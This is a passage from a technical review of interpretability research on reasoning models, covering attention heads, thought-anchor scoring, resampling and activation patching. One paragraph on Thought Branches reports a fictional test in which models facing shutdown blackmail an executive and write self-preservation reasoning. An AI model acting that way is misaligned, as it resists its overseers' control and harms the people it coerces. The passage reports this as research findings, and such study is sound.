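A head would produce all the features of these plots if it simply attended to earlier text resembling what the model is currently writing, without recognising a solution path. If an answer restates the first solution in the trace, the line moves forward because the matching passages appear in the same order. It stops near "wait" because the first solution ends there. If the model then checks its work by going through the solution again, every passage in the answer has two matches, and the plot shows two parallel lines.

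In partial reply, Zhang and colleagues identified each model's ten strongest induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, and its ten strongest retrieval heads, which copy facts out of long documents. They found little overlap with the reasoning-focus heads and so suggest that those heads do something new. But the test for induction heads used short, almost exact repetitions such as "one two three one two three", so a head that matches a paraphrase with its original could do badly on it. A head could also rank eleventh and not be counted as overlapping. The Llama-based model has 1,024 heads, so two unrelated lists of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average.

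A simple control would be to have the same model summarise a text that contains no reasoning. If the same line appears in the same heads' attention maps, it comes from restating a text. This control would not show whether the answer depends on the steps in the trace or only on its conclusion. To test that, researchers have to make the steps and the conclusion disagree.

In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) tested three small models trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason. Liu took GSM8K problems that each model had solved, edited the model's written steps and had it produce only the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The sets of problems differ slightly between rows.

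| Text before the answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original steps and conclusion | 100 | 99.6 | 60.4 |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer first appears | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| No steps | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Correct steps hardly helped when they ended in a wrong number, and the Qwen and Llama models gave that number over 90% of the time. The models did better when Liu removed the number, so they could make some use of the steps but copied a stated answer if there was one. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters copied more selectively.

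Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, ran a similar test that included the larger Qwen-based model from Zhang and colleagues' study, using worked solutions from GSM8K rather than from the models themselves. When correct steps ended with a wrong answer, the distilled DeepSeek model and two ordinary models of about the same size each fell to 2% accuracy or less. Qwen2.5-32B followed the wrong answer only about 1% of the time, so these results may not apply to large models.

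Garcia also corrupted the last third of each solution. This lowered the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 percentage points if the solution ended with a line stating the answer, but by only 4 points if Garcia had removed that line first, so most of the apparent importance of the final steps came from the answer line.

A model that copies its answer from the trace may still have worked it out there, in which case the answer depends indirectly on the steps that led to it. Garcia found that models had rarely settled on their final answer early in the reasoning. A slanted line across the whole trace would, however, mislead readers if they took it to mean that the model was using each step again.

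Basu and Chakraborty used a different control: they compared attention on real traces with attention on the same traces with their sentences shuffled. On GSM8K, their measure was 26% for real traces and 19% for shuffled ones in Qwen3-8B, and 9% and 3% in a DeepSeek-R1 model. With 50 examples per task, these differences are uncertain. Shuffling moves the sentences but keeps their words, so a head that matches text can still attend to the matching words. The control can therefore distinguish attention to content from attention to position, but not copying text from using it.

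### What the patching experiment adds

Zhang and colleagues ran an activation-patching experiment to test whether the answer depends on the trace. It required pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. A language model generated 200 pairs. The researchers removed pairs with candidate answers longer than one token or with overlong responses, which left 59 pairs for the Llama-based model and 67 and 22 for the two Qwen-based ones.

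Each model wrote a trace and an answer for both questions. Patching requires matching positions, so the researchers replaced the end of every trace with a standard sentence stating the conclusion, cut off every answer just before the final number or word, and padded the texts to equal length. At each layer, they then copied the residual stream at one token in the first text to the same position in the second and measured how much the prediction changed.

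The measure starts from the logit difference, LD, which is the model's raw score for one candidate answer minus its score for the other:

effect = (LD after patching − LD of second text) / (LD of first text − LD of second text)

An effect of 0 means that patching changed nothing, and 1 means that the model's preference became as strong as in the first text. In the pentagon example, patching the stated answer in the trace had an effect of up to about 0.5. Whether an effect of that size flips the answer depends on the logit differences in the two texts. If the difference is 6 in the first text and −6 in the second, an effect of 0.5 brings it to 0, a tie. If the values are 8 and −4, the same effect brings it to 2 and the answer flips. The paper states that such changes can flip the answer, but it gives no flip rates.

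The experiment adds to the maps by showing that the answer depends on what the model has stored at a particular token of the trace, and roughly where that information moves. Patching the trace token has an effect in early and middle layers and then loses it, while patching the last token before the answer begins to have an effect at about the same depth. This change happens near the layers that contain the reasoning-focus heads.

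The patching experiment doesn't show that those heads move the information, because the researchers patched the residual stream and not individual heads. It also doesn't test the slanted line. The patched token was the stated conclusion, in a sentence the researchers had written, so the result is what one would expect if the model copies its conclusion. The effect was stronger when that sentence contained the same "boxed" formatting command as the answer, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that an induction head may contribute by matching the two commands. Patching an intermediate step while leaving the stated conclusion unchanged would test more directly whether the model uses the reasoning to produce its answer.

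They also used one of the heads to investigate a mistake. The smallest model had to simplify 4(3r³ + 5r − 6) − 6(2r³ − r² + 4r) and lost the constant term, −24, after writing "C is 0" in its trace. As the model wrote this, the head attended about five times as much as the average head to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The researchers infer that the model confused the constant with the r³ term. This is plausible, but the same head also attended to the correct value, −24, and the remark about 0r³ is worded like "C is 0". Deleting the remark and letting the model continue would show whether the mistake depended on it.

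### Naming heads by their shape

Other researchers have assigned roles to heads based on the shapes in the heads' attention plots. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) prompted Qwen3-8B to solve a ProofWriter puzzle in a semi-formal notation that numbers the rules and keeps a list of known facts. They named three kinds of head from the last layer's plots for this one example. In an anchor head, tokens attend mainly to themselves, which the researchers believe preserves information about the premises. An aggregation head has vertical stripes where later tokens attend to a newly derived fact. A copy head has short diagonals, for instance where the model derives "Gary is round" and then repeats it in the list of facts.

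The copy head is the most convincing of the three, because its diagonals line up with repeated text. The other two roles are doubtful in the last layer, because no later layer uses its output. A head there can affect only the next token, so it can preserve a premise for use several steps later only through the token the model writes.

To test the idea, Nguyen and colleagues first selected heads automatically. They marked every cell with a weight above 0.04 as bright and calculated what fraction of bright cells had another bright cell one row down and one column to the right. They classed heads with a fraction above 0.3 as anchor or copy heads. A head that always attends to the previous token would also pass, since its plot is a diagonal line. The researchers then strengthened the selected heads' attention from each rule's number to the text of that rule and blocked their attention to other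 rules.

On 600 ProofWriter puzzles, accuracy rose from 79.67% to 82.50% for Qwen3-32B, a gain of 17 puzzles, and from 65.00% to 67.50% for OLMo-2 32B. Phi-4 stayed at 76.33%. Linking rule numbers to rule texts seems to help some models, but this is weak evidence that the heads play their named roles. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, accuracy also improved when the researchers changed the aggregation heads instead, or all heads at once. They altered attention only while the model was processing the prompt, whereas the patterns that had suggested the roles came from the text it generated. To test whether copy heads copy, they would have had to block those short diagonals and check whether the list of facts then contained errors.

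### A task with a known target

Much of the ambiguity in these studies comes from not knowing in advance which part of a trace the model should attend to. Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* by hiding a known number of short records in a passage of about 10,000 tokens and asking Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B to count them. Both models can answer directly or after writing a trace, in which they typically list the records one by one.

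The researchers looked at the row that produces the first token of each item in the list. For each successive item, some heads attended mainly to the next record in the passage. This produces a stepped diagonal in the plot, much like the line between answer and trace. Matching the item's text cannot explain this diagonal, though, because the model has not yet written the item when the head attends to the record. The model must have some way of keeping its place. The task also involves copying, since the model has to fetch the records from the passage.

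When the models answered directly, the selected heads instead spread their attention over many records. Shan and colleagues chose these heads on one set of prompts, then disabled them on another set at the token where the model gives its count. The count changed by an average of 54.5% of the true number in Qwen and 24.7% in Gemma, compared with 4.0% and 6.0% for random heads from the same layers. These figures apply only to direct answers, not to the stepped diagonal. However, choosing heads from their plots and then testing them on new prompts against random heads would work equally well for the reasoning-focus heads.

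## Whether heavily attended reasoning steps are the ones that matter

If several heads concentrate on the same few sentences of a reasoning trace, the other steps seem to depend on those sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues tested this by scoring each sentence both by how much attention it received and by how much changed without it. They call sentences with an outsized influence on the rest of the trace "thought anchors".

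They gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B 1,000 competition problems, ten times each, and selected ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They kept one correct and one incorrect response to each of the ten, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into eight kinds, including planning, recalling facts, computing, checking and "uncertainty management", which covers doubts and changes of direction.

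### Three ways to score a sentence

The first measure is resampling. To score a sentence S, the researchers cut the trace just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation opens with a new sentence in place of S and leads to its own answer. They also ran 100 continuations that kept S, and compared the two sets of answers. A replacement that says the same thing as S reveals little about S, so they counted only replacements with a clearly different meaning, as judged by a separate model that compares sentences. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

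importance(S) = KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after S)

KL divergence is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions diverge. Suppose the model answers 19 in 90% of the continuations that keep S, and 20 in the other 10%. If replacing S with a different sentence changes the split to 40% and 60%, the importance of S is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.1) = 0.75. If the split only moves to 85% and 15%, the importance is 0.01.

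Earlier studies had usually interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. That method underestimates the effect of plans, because the model has not yet done the calculation that the plan sets up. In these traces, computing sentences had the largest effect when the model was forced to answer, but planning and uncertainty sentences had the largest effect under resampling.

The same continuations show how a sentence affects later ones. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence meaning "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39.

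To measure attention, the researchers started with each head's map of average attention between sentences. For each sentence, they averaged the attention it received from later sentences, leaving out those that closely followed it. This gives every head one score per sentence. To find heads that favour a few sentences, they calculated the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few scores are far from the rest. Among 100 sentences, the kurtosis is 98 if one receives all the attention, 18 if five share it equally, and 1 if 50 do. The heads with the highest kurtosis are the receiver heads, and a sentence's receiver score is the average attention it gets from the top 16, 32 or 64 of them, depending on the analysis.

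Kurtosis doesn't depend on the total amount of attention. A head that sends 99% of its attention to the start-of-text token and the remaining 1% to a single sentence can have the same kurtosis as a head that gives that sentence half its attention.

The third measure blocks attention. The researchers ran the finished trace through the model again and prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They measured the change in the model's probabilities for each later token, again as a KL divergence, and averaged the logarithms of these changes over each later sentence. Blocking is meant to isolate the direct effect of one sentence on another, because the text stays the same. Resampling also captures indirect effects, because all the text after the replaced sentence can change.

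### How closely the measures agree

Receiver heads are fairly consistent from one problem to another. Heads' kurtosis on half of the problems correlated at 0.67 with their kurtosis on the other half. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Much of this agreement is therefore not specific to receiver heads and could come from something that affects most heads, such as a sentence's position.

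The table shows how well the three measures agree, averaged over the 20 traces. The last column assumes normally distributed scores and converts each correlation into the share of pairs that two measures would put in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing.

| Comparison | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver score and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 | 57% |
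| Receiver score and effect of blocking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Blocking and resampling, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 57% |
| Blocking and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 62% |

The association between receiver attention and resampled effect is probably real, since it was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, but receiver attention is a poor guide to the effect of any single sentence. A reader who picks the more attended of two sentences from a trace will pick the more influential one about 57 times in 100. Of the ten most attended sentences in a trace of 144, one or two would be among the ten most influential, compared with 0.7 for ten sentences picked at random. Receiver attention accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the ranking of effects (0.22 squared is about 0.05).

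Measurement noise lowers these figures. Only continuations in which the replacement sentence differs from the original are used, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become unreliable with fewer than ten such continuations. If half of the variation in the resampled effects were noise, a measured correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.31, which would still be too weak to identify which individual steps matter.

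Blocking and resampling are both causal measures, but they don't agree much better with each other than receiver attention agrees with either. The comparison isn't exact, because the first two rows of the table concern single sentences and the last two concern pairs, which are noisier. Even so, the weakness of attention as a measure can't explain all the low figures. The two causal measures should disagree about a sentence that has a large direct effect on the next few lines but no effect on the final answer.

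Neither of the attention correlations concerns the final answer. The study's only evidence about the answer is a comparison between kinds of sentence, in which attention and importance partly match. Planning and uncertainty sentences scored high on both receiver attention and counterfactual importance. Checking sentences also received a lot of attention but had little effect on the answer. The pattern may also depend on the subject: *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, a short project on legal reasoning by JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, found anchors that centred on facts.

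### One trace in detail

Bogdan and colleagues show how the measures can work together on a problem that asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

Resampling shows that the model's chance of reaching the right answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as it settles on the wrong answer, 20. The chance jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. The study lists five alternatives that the model wrote at this point. Three led to a wrong answer and two to the right one, but one of those two also proposed converting to decimal. The researchers filter out alternatives that mean the same as the original sentence, because counting this one as a replacement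 would have made sentence 13 look less important than it was. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's role at all.

The sentences that the receiver heads attend to heavily mark stages in the trace. They include sentence 20, which starts the calculation of the decimal value, sentence 34, which recalls the formula for the number of binary digits, sentence 42, which notes the conflict with the earlier answer, and sentence 46, which states a plan to check the work. Blocking attention to individual sentences shows links between some of the stages. Blocking sentence 12, which first expresses doubt about the answer 20, affects sentence 43, which restates the conflicting result, and sentence 66, which explains the discrepancy. Blocking sentence 32, which contains the decimal value, affects the plan to check that value at sentence 46 and the confirmation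 at sentence 59.

Sentences 46 and 59 stand out in both the attention and the blocking results, so the methods agree on part of the structure. The methods agree less on sentence 13, the step that led to the correct answer. It is not one of the heavily attended examples, and Bogdan and colleagues highlight it because of its resampling score. From attention alone, a reader could have worked out where the stages begin, though most of them are also apparent from the text, but could not have worked out that the outcome depended on sentence 13.

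### Other explanations for the correlation

A sentence's position affects its receiver score in two opposite ways, as Bogdan and colleagues explain in an appendix. Early in a trace, attention is divided among fewer sentences, so each can receive a larger share. Two prominent sentences might share it at sentence 20, for example, and ten at sentence 100. But sentences also attend more to recent text, which favours late sentences because everything that follows them is close by. The researchers see no reason why these effects should cancel out. They looked for signs that position undermined their findings and found none, but their only correction for it was to leave out the closest sentences.

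A sentence's position could make attention and influence correlate even if nothing else links them. Suppose early sentences get more attention because they compete with fewer other sentences, and also have more effect because the approach is not yet fixed. The two scores would then be correlated even if the heads' attention did not depend on the sentences' content. Comparing only sentences at similar positions would test this.

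The type of sentence could have the same effect. If receiver heads simply favour sentences that begin with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and such sentences tend to matter more than computations, attention would predict influence across a trace without distinguishing the changes of direction that matter from those that don't. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes two checking steps from one solution to a geometry problem. The first, which questions the problem setup, did not change the probability of the model's final answer, while the second, which questions the placement of point A, raised it from about 52% to 94%. The study does not measure attention, but pairs like this would make a good test of it. If an attention score ranked the second step above the first, it would contain information that the type of sentence does not.

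Du and colleagues also found a different ranking of sentence types from Bogdan and colleagues. They estimated the value of every step in a small Qwen3 model's reasoning from 50 continuations. When the model reasoned at length and answered correctly, computing steps and expressions of uncertainty were among those that most often mattered. In Bogdan and colleagues' traces, computing sentences had little effect and received the least attention from receiver heads. The two groups divided traces and defined importance differently, so their results do not directly conflict, but it is not safe to generalise that planning matters and computing doesn't.

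On easier problems, a bright stripe is less likely to mark a step that changed anything. In 61% of the small Qwen3 model's long-reasoning responses, a correct answer was already more likely than not at the first step and remained so throughout, which left less for any step to change. A receiver score still ranks the sentences in such a trace, so one comes first even if it had little effect. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems with uncertain outcomes, which is the right setting for finding influential sentences.

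Attention sinks like those Wong and colleagues found in the middle of reasoning traces could also raise a sentence's receiver score without giving it any influence. Sentences in the traces Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged about 29 tokens. In a sentence of that length, a single token with an attention weight of 0.29 is enough to bring the average weight to 0.01, whereas attention spread evenly over 4,208 tokens would give an average of about 0.0002.

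### Removing the receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also tested how disabling receiver heads affects the model's accuracy. They ran the model 16 times on each of 32 problems of intermediate difficulty, first intact and then with many receiver heads disabled. For comparison, they disabled the same number of other heads in the same layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Heads disabled | Receiver heads | Other heads |
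|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 64.1 |
| 256 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| 512 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

Disabling 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. With 256 disabled, the gap was about four points, which is small compared with the uncertainty of roughly ten points in each figure. With 512 disabled, more than a quarter of all heads in the model, the gap of 9.6 points was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Even then, disabling the other heads produced about three quarters of the loss.

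The result is evidence that heads with high kurtosis, as a large group, matter somewhat more than others. It only weakly supports the receiver score, which comes from at most the top 64 heads, because disabling twice that many had no detectable effect. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the long traces may have given the model time to recover from errors, but other heads may have compensated instead. Disabling a head also removes everything else it does, so the experiment doesn't show that accuracy fell because the model could no longer attend to important sentences.

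An independent researcher later disabled 20 receiver heads in two of DeepSeek's distilled models and repeated the resampling on a single problem. Planning sentences became about twice as important, while computing sentences became less important. Disabling 20 random heads made most kinds of sentence less important. But the experiment used only 12 continuations, and an accuracy near 50% estimated from 12 attempts has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so differences between kinds of sentence on one problem could easily be due to chance.

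It is also uncertain whether training a model to reason produces receiver heads. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the Qwen reasoning model and its base model. The most attended sentences received 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. They found no such difference between the distilled Llama model and its base, and call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

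The blog post *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary instruction-following model, on 100 school mathematics problems. It defines receiver heads as the top 1% of heads in each model by kurtosis, which yields 12 of 1,152 in Qwen and 3 of 272 in Gemma. Because the definition fixes these counts, they can't show which model has more receiver heads. These heads are mostly in late layers in Qwen and in early layers in Gemma.

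The blog's author points out that Gemma's instruction training or the different lengths of the traces could explain this. The model family could also explain it, since receiver heads were also concentrated in late layers in the Qwen-based model that Bogdan and colleagues studied, but not in their Llama-based one, although both are reasoning models.

### When a removed step comes back

Resampling has a weakness as a standard for judging attention because the model can write a removed idea again a few sentences later. The answer then stays the same, and the removed sentence looks unimportant even if the model needed the idea to reach the answer. To address this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, track the sentence's content through the whole continuation. If a similar sentence reappears, they resample from that point, repeating until the content no longer returns.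 The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculate its importance using only continuations where the content never returns.

Their main test was a fictional scenario in which a model working as an email assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers took 20 traces ending in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and ran 100 continuations per sentence. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure. Under the stricter one, plans stood out, and statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had almost no effect. These statements were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after about one to four rounds.

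The correlation of 0.22 was calculated with the original measure of influence. If plans tend to return after removal, that measure underestimates their effect, and some heavily attended sentences may have had more influence than they appeared to. Repeating the comparison with the stricter measure could raise or lower the correlation. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues list as a main takeaway that methods based on the text and on the model's internals "converge on same sentences". The published correlations support this as a tendency, but they are too low for a reader to expect the methods to agree on a particular sentence.

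Macar and colleagues also compared ways to change a trace. In the blackmail scenario, inserting a handwritten doubt or a sentence from another trace had little effect on the outcome, but a doubt that the model itself wrote at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. The model may ignore or correct text that it would not have written. Using the model's own alternatives, as Li and colleagues did with single tokens, avoids this problem.

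The advantage was less clear in mathematics, the subject of most attention studies. There, 32% of the model's own sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 9% of the handwritten ones. In the blackmail scenario, the figures were 11% and 25%. Blocking attention is also unnatural, because the model has to continue a text with part of it hidden. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore checked blocking against resampling.

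### Attention as a first filter

Resampling one trace requires generating some 30 million tokens, because each of its 144 sentences needs 100 continuations averaging about 2,100 tokens. Attention scores need only a single pass over 4,208 tokens. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that receiver scores may be useful because they take so little compute, and even a weak signal can help to decide which sentences to resample first.

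A filter of this kind will miss most of the influential sentences, which is a problem if nobody tests the ones it selects. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a method that uses receiver-head attention to choose which sentences to delete from a trace, and labels the ten highest-scoring sentences the trace's "thought anchors". The name comes from a study that also used causal measures, but this method's scores are based only on attention.

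There may be better ways to filter heads. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts with steps already labelled as essential or redundant and looks for heads that attend more to the essential ones while the model writes its answer. This is more direct than choosing heads by kurtosis, which is high when a head concentrates on any sentence, essential or not. But the labels are hard to obtain for difficult problems, because exploratory steps can look redundant and still contribute to the solution.

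A model's activations can also help identify important reasoning steps with little computation. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish steps the model needed for a correct answer from those it could do without. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at most 60% for a strong language model that read only the text. These figures are not directly comparable with the 57% for receiver attention, because whether a step can be removed is a different standard from counterfactual importance. The labels also came from a gradient method applied to the same models, which may have favoured the probes, although Nikankin and colleagues ran a control with other labels. The probes read each step's activations before the model had written anything after it,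 whereas a receiver score depends on attention from later sentences.

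## What removing and patching heads adds

Attention scores and probes can suggest which parts of a text affect a model's output, but neither changes the model. To show that an output depends on a particular head, researchers have to interfere with that head and check whether the output changes. Bogdan and colleagues disabled hundreds of receiver heads, and Zhang and colleagues similarly copied activations from a model's processing of one text into its processing of another. These methods come from work on much smaller models, in which researchers could trace the role of individual heads from the input to the predicted word.

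### Ablation, activation patching and path patching

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero so that it adds nothing to the residual stream. However, later layers may rely on the head's average output, so removing it can disturb them even if the head carried no information about the task. Mean ablation therefore replaces the output with its average over a set of reference texts. Suppose a head adds 12 in some direction when a sentence is about Mary and 8 when it is about John. For a sentence about Mary, zero ablation removes the whole 12, while mean ablation replaces it with 10, the average of the two, and so removes only the information about which name it was.

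Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it produced on one other text, then runs the rest of the model. If the prediction changes, it depends on information that differs between the two texts and passes through that head. The result doesn't show how the head affects the prediction. The head may directly raise a word's score, or it may change a later head's query and therefore where that later head attends.

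Path patching separates these routes by passing the replaced output only to a chosen receiver, such as the final prediction or the queries of one later head, while the other heads keep their original outputs. Suppose patching a head narrows the score gap between two candidate words by 2.0 in total. The gap narrows by 0.2 when only the final prediction receives the replaced output, and by 1.7 when only a later head's queries receive it. In that case, the patched head acts mainly by changing where the later head attends.

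### A circuit for completing a sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) combines these methods to explain how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model's raw score for the right name averaged 3.56 higher than its score for the wrong one. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

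The researchers built their reference texts from the same sentence templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Ben went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". This keeps the grammar but removes the repeated name, which is the clue that rules out "John". Averaging over the original sentences would have preserved that clue, because each of them repeats a name.

They worked backwards from the prediction, using path patching, and found that only a few heads, all near the end of the model, had a large direct effect on the score gap. Patching three of them reduced the gap sharply. These three heads gave an average attention weight of 0.59 to the right name. To test what the heads do with a name, they passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV circuit, as if the head were attending to nothing else. The name they put in was among the five highest-scoring output tokens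 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads name movers.

A name mover's plot shows that it attends more to "Mary" than to "John", but not why. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in earlier layers that cause this difference. When the researchers patched these heads, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". The four heads attend mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and they promote "Mary" by reducing the name movers' attention to the first "John". Their plots alone don't show this effect and could lead a reader to think that they promote "John".

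### Similar plots, opposite effects

Patching two heads in the last two layers widened the gap instead, so these heads normally lower the model's preference for the right answer. Like the name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the score of whatever name they attend to. In the OV test with the sign of the output reversed, they scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers help the model hedge, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

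An attention plot doesn't show whether a head is a name mover or a negative name mover. The same problem could affect studies of reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues selected their reasoning-focus heads by how much attention each head directs from the answer to the trace, so their selection could include heads that attend to a conclusion and make it less likely.

### Backup heads

Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the score gap by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over the name movers' role. They selected the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these closely resembled ordinary name movers. The other four behaved in more varied ways, including two that attended equally to both names. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes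 from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

A small loss after ablation can therefore mean that a head does nothing, or that other heads can replace it, as may have happened in Bogdan and colleagues' test of receiver heads.

Redundancy also makes it difficult to know when a circuit is complete, because a circuit can closely match the model's output while leaving out heads that are involved. The full circuit of 26 heads reproduces the model's score gap to within 0.46 when all other heads are mean-ablated. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads comes even closer, within 0.1, although the researchers had shown that those heads are involved.

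For a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and checked whether both still behaved alike. The circuit and the model did behave alike when the heads were chosen at random or removed by whole class, but a search for the worst cases found selections where the two score gaps differed by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56. Even this circuit is incomplete, though researchers still use it as a reference point. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a 2026 study of the same model and task, chose the task partly because it could compare its findings with the known heads.

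### A diagonal as half of a mechanism

The circuit also contains previous-token heads, whose plots show a diagonal with an offset of 1. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on these previous-token heads.

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At "Potter", a previous-token head attends to "Harry" and adds to Potter's vector the information that "Harry" came just before it. At the second "Harry", the induction head's query matches that information, so it attends to "Potter" and makes "Potter" more likely as the next token. The induction head would have nothing to match without the previous-token head, but the previous-token head's plot looks the same at "Potter" as at every other word.

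In the sentence about the store, Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend from the second "John" to the token just after the first one, as induction heads would. Using path patching, they traced the keys at that token back to two previous-token heads. On repeated sequences of random tokens, the previous-token heads attended mainly to the token before, and the first two heads behaved like induction heads.

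In this circuit, however, the induction heads unusually pass on the position of the first "John", which the name movers then avoid. Two heads that attend directly from the second "John" to the first do the same. The researchers tested this by patching in outputs from other sentences. When the position of the first "John" differed, the score gap fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the four heads that steer the name movers. When only the name differed, it fell by less than 8% as much. An induction pattern in a plot therefore does not establish that the head is predicting the next word from an earlier repetition.

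### Heads that check a Countdown answer

The clearest result of this kind in a reasoning model concerns self-verification. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's recipe for R1 to train Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the puzzle of combining given numbers to reach a target. Training made the model's traces extremely uniform: it lists one attempt after another and marks each as "(this works)" or, if the attempt misses a target of 28, for example, "(not 28)". The researchers therefore knew exactly where the model judges an attempt.

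The work started from attention plots. An earlier blog post, *The Role of Attention for TinyZero Countdown*, describes a puzzle with a target of 62. Once the model had computed 62, several heads attended to earlier occurrences of it. When 29 heads, picked by eye, were switched off, the model again computed 62 but labelled it "not 62". This was a single example, with no comparison group of other heads.

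Lee and colleagues ran the test systematically. They selected the 33 heads, out of 576, that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number when the model had reached the right answer. On 300 puzzles the model had originally solved, they set the outputs of these heads to zero whenever the model was about to judge an attempt. The model then almost always rejected correct solutions and kept searching. Disabling just three heads, all in layer 17, was nearly as effective.

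The paper concludes that "previous-token heads" are mainly responsible for self-verification, but it uses the term for heads that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Their plots have a bright cell wherever the target appears in the prompt, not a diagonal, like those of the GPT-2 heads that attend from the second "John" to the first. So the result is not evidence that a diagonal in a trace shows a model checking its work.

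Lee and colleagues' results do show that attention can be a good guide when researchers know in advance which token should matter. Disabling the eight heads that attended most to the target stopped verification completely. To find the smaller set of three, they also used the model's weights to measure how strongly each head's output could activate certain feed-forward units that promote words like "success". One of the three was not among the top eight by attention. Disabling the three heads reduced most of these units' activations to around zero or below. By contrast, switching off the units themselves made the model less certain, but it usually still wrote "this works".

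Part of the reason is that a unit can contribute even when it looks inactive. The model also has units that promote words like "failed". When these look inactive, their activations are slightly negative rather than zero, which pushes the output a little towards success. Disabling both groups of units disrupted verification more than disabling only the success units.

Neither set of heads is the whole mechanism. Other rankings produced sets of 12, 15 and 17 heads whose removal also disabled verification, and Lee and colleagues claim only to have found critical components. They also repeated the experiment on the distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in which Bogdan and colleagues had studied receiver heads. This model solved Countdown when given five examples in the prompt. Because the examples made the prompts longer, Lee and colleagues lowered the attention threshold to 5%, and 552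 of the model's 1,920 heads passed.

Disabling these heads mostly delayed verification. The model would reject a correct solution, then write "Wait" and accept it. A reasoning model can thus recover from an ablation through the text it writes, as well as through backup heads, so an ablation that changes one judgement may not change the final answer.

Countdown is also an unusually easy case for this method, because the model can check its work by comparing a result with a number in the prompt. A proof or a medical diagnosis comes with no such number to compare against, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that the same heads would be involved in checking one.

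### Heads that appear during reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, asked whether training a model to reason creates new specialised heads. They extracted circuits from models before and after training, and called a head emergent if it appeared only in the later circuit. Patching every connection between components would take too long, so they estimated each effect from gradients. They multiplied the difference in a component's output between two texts by how sensitive the model's prediction was to that difference, averaged over several steps between the texts. They kept the 5,000 highest-scoring connections.

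Both texts began with the same problem. One continued with the opening of a reasoning model's response, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the other with the opening of an ordinary model's response, such as "To determine the". A head could therefore be in the circuit because it helps produce the conversational opening, even if it doesn't help solve the problem.

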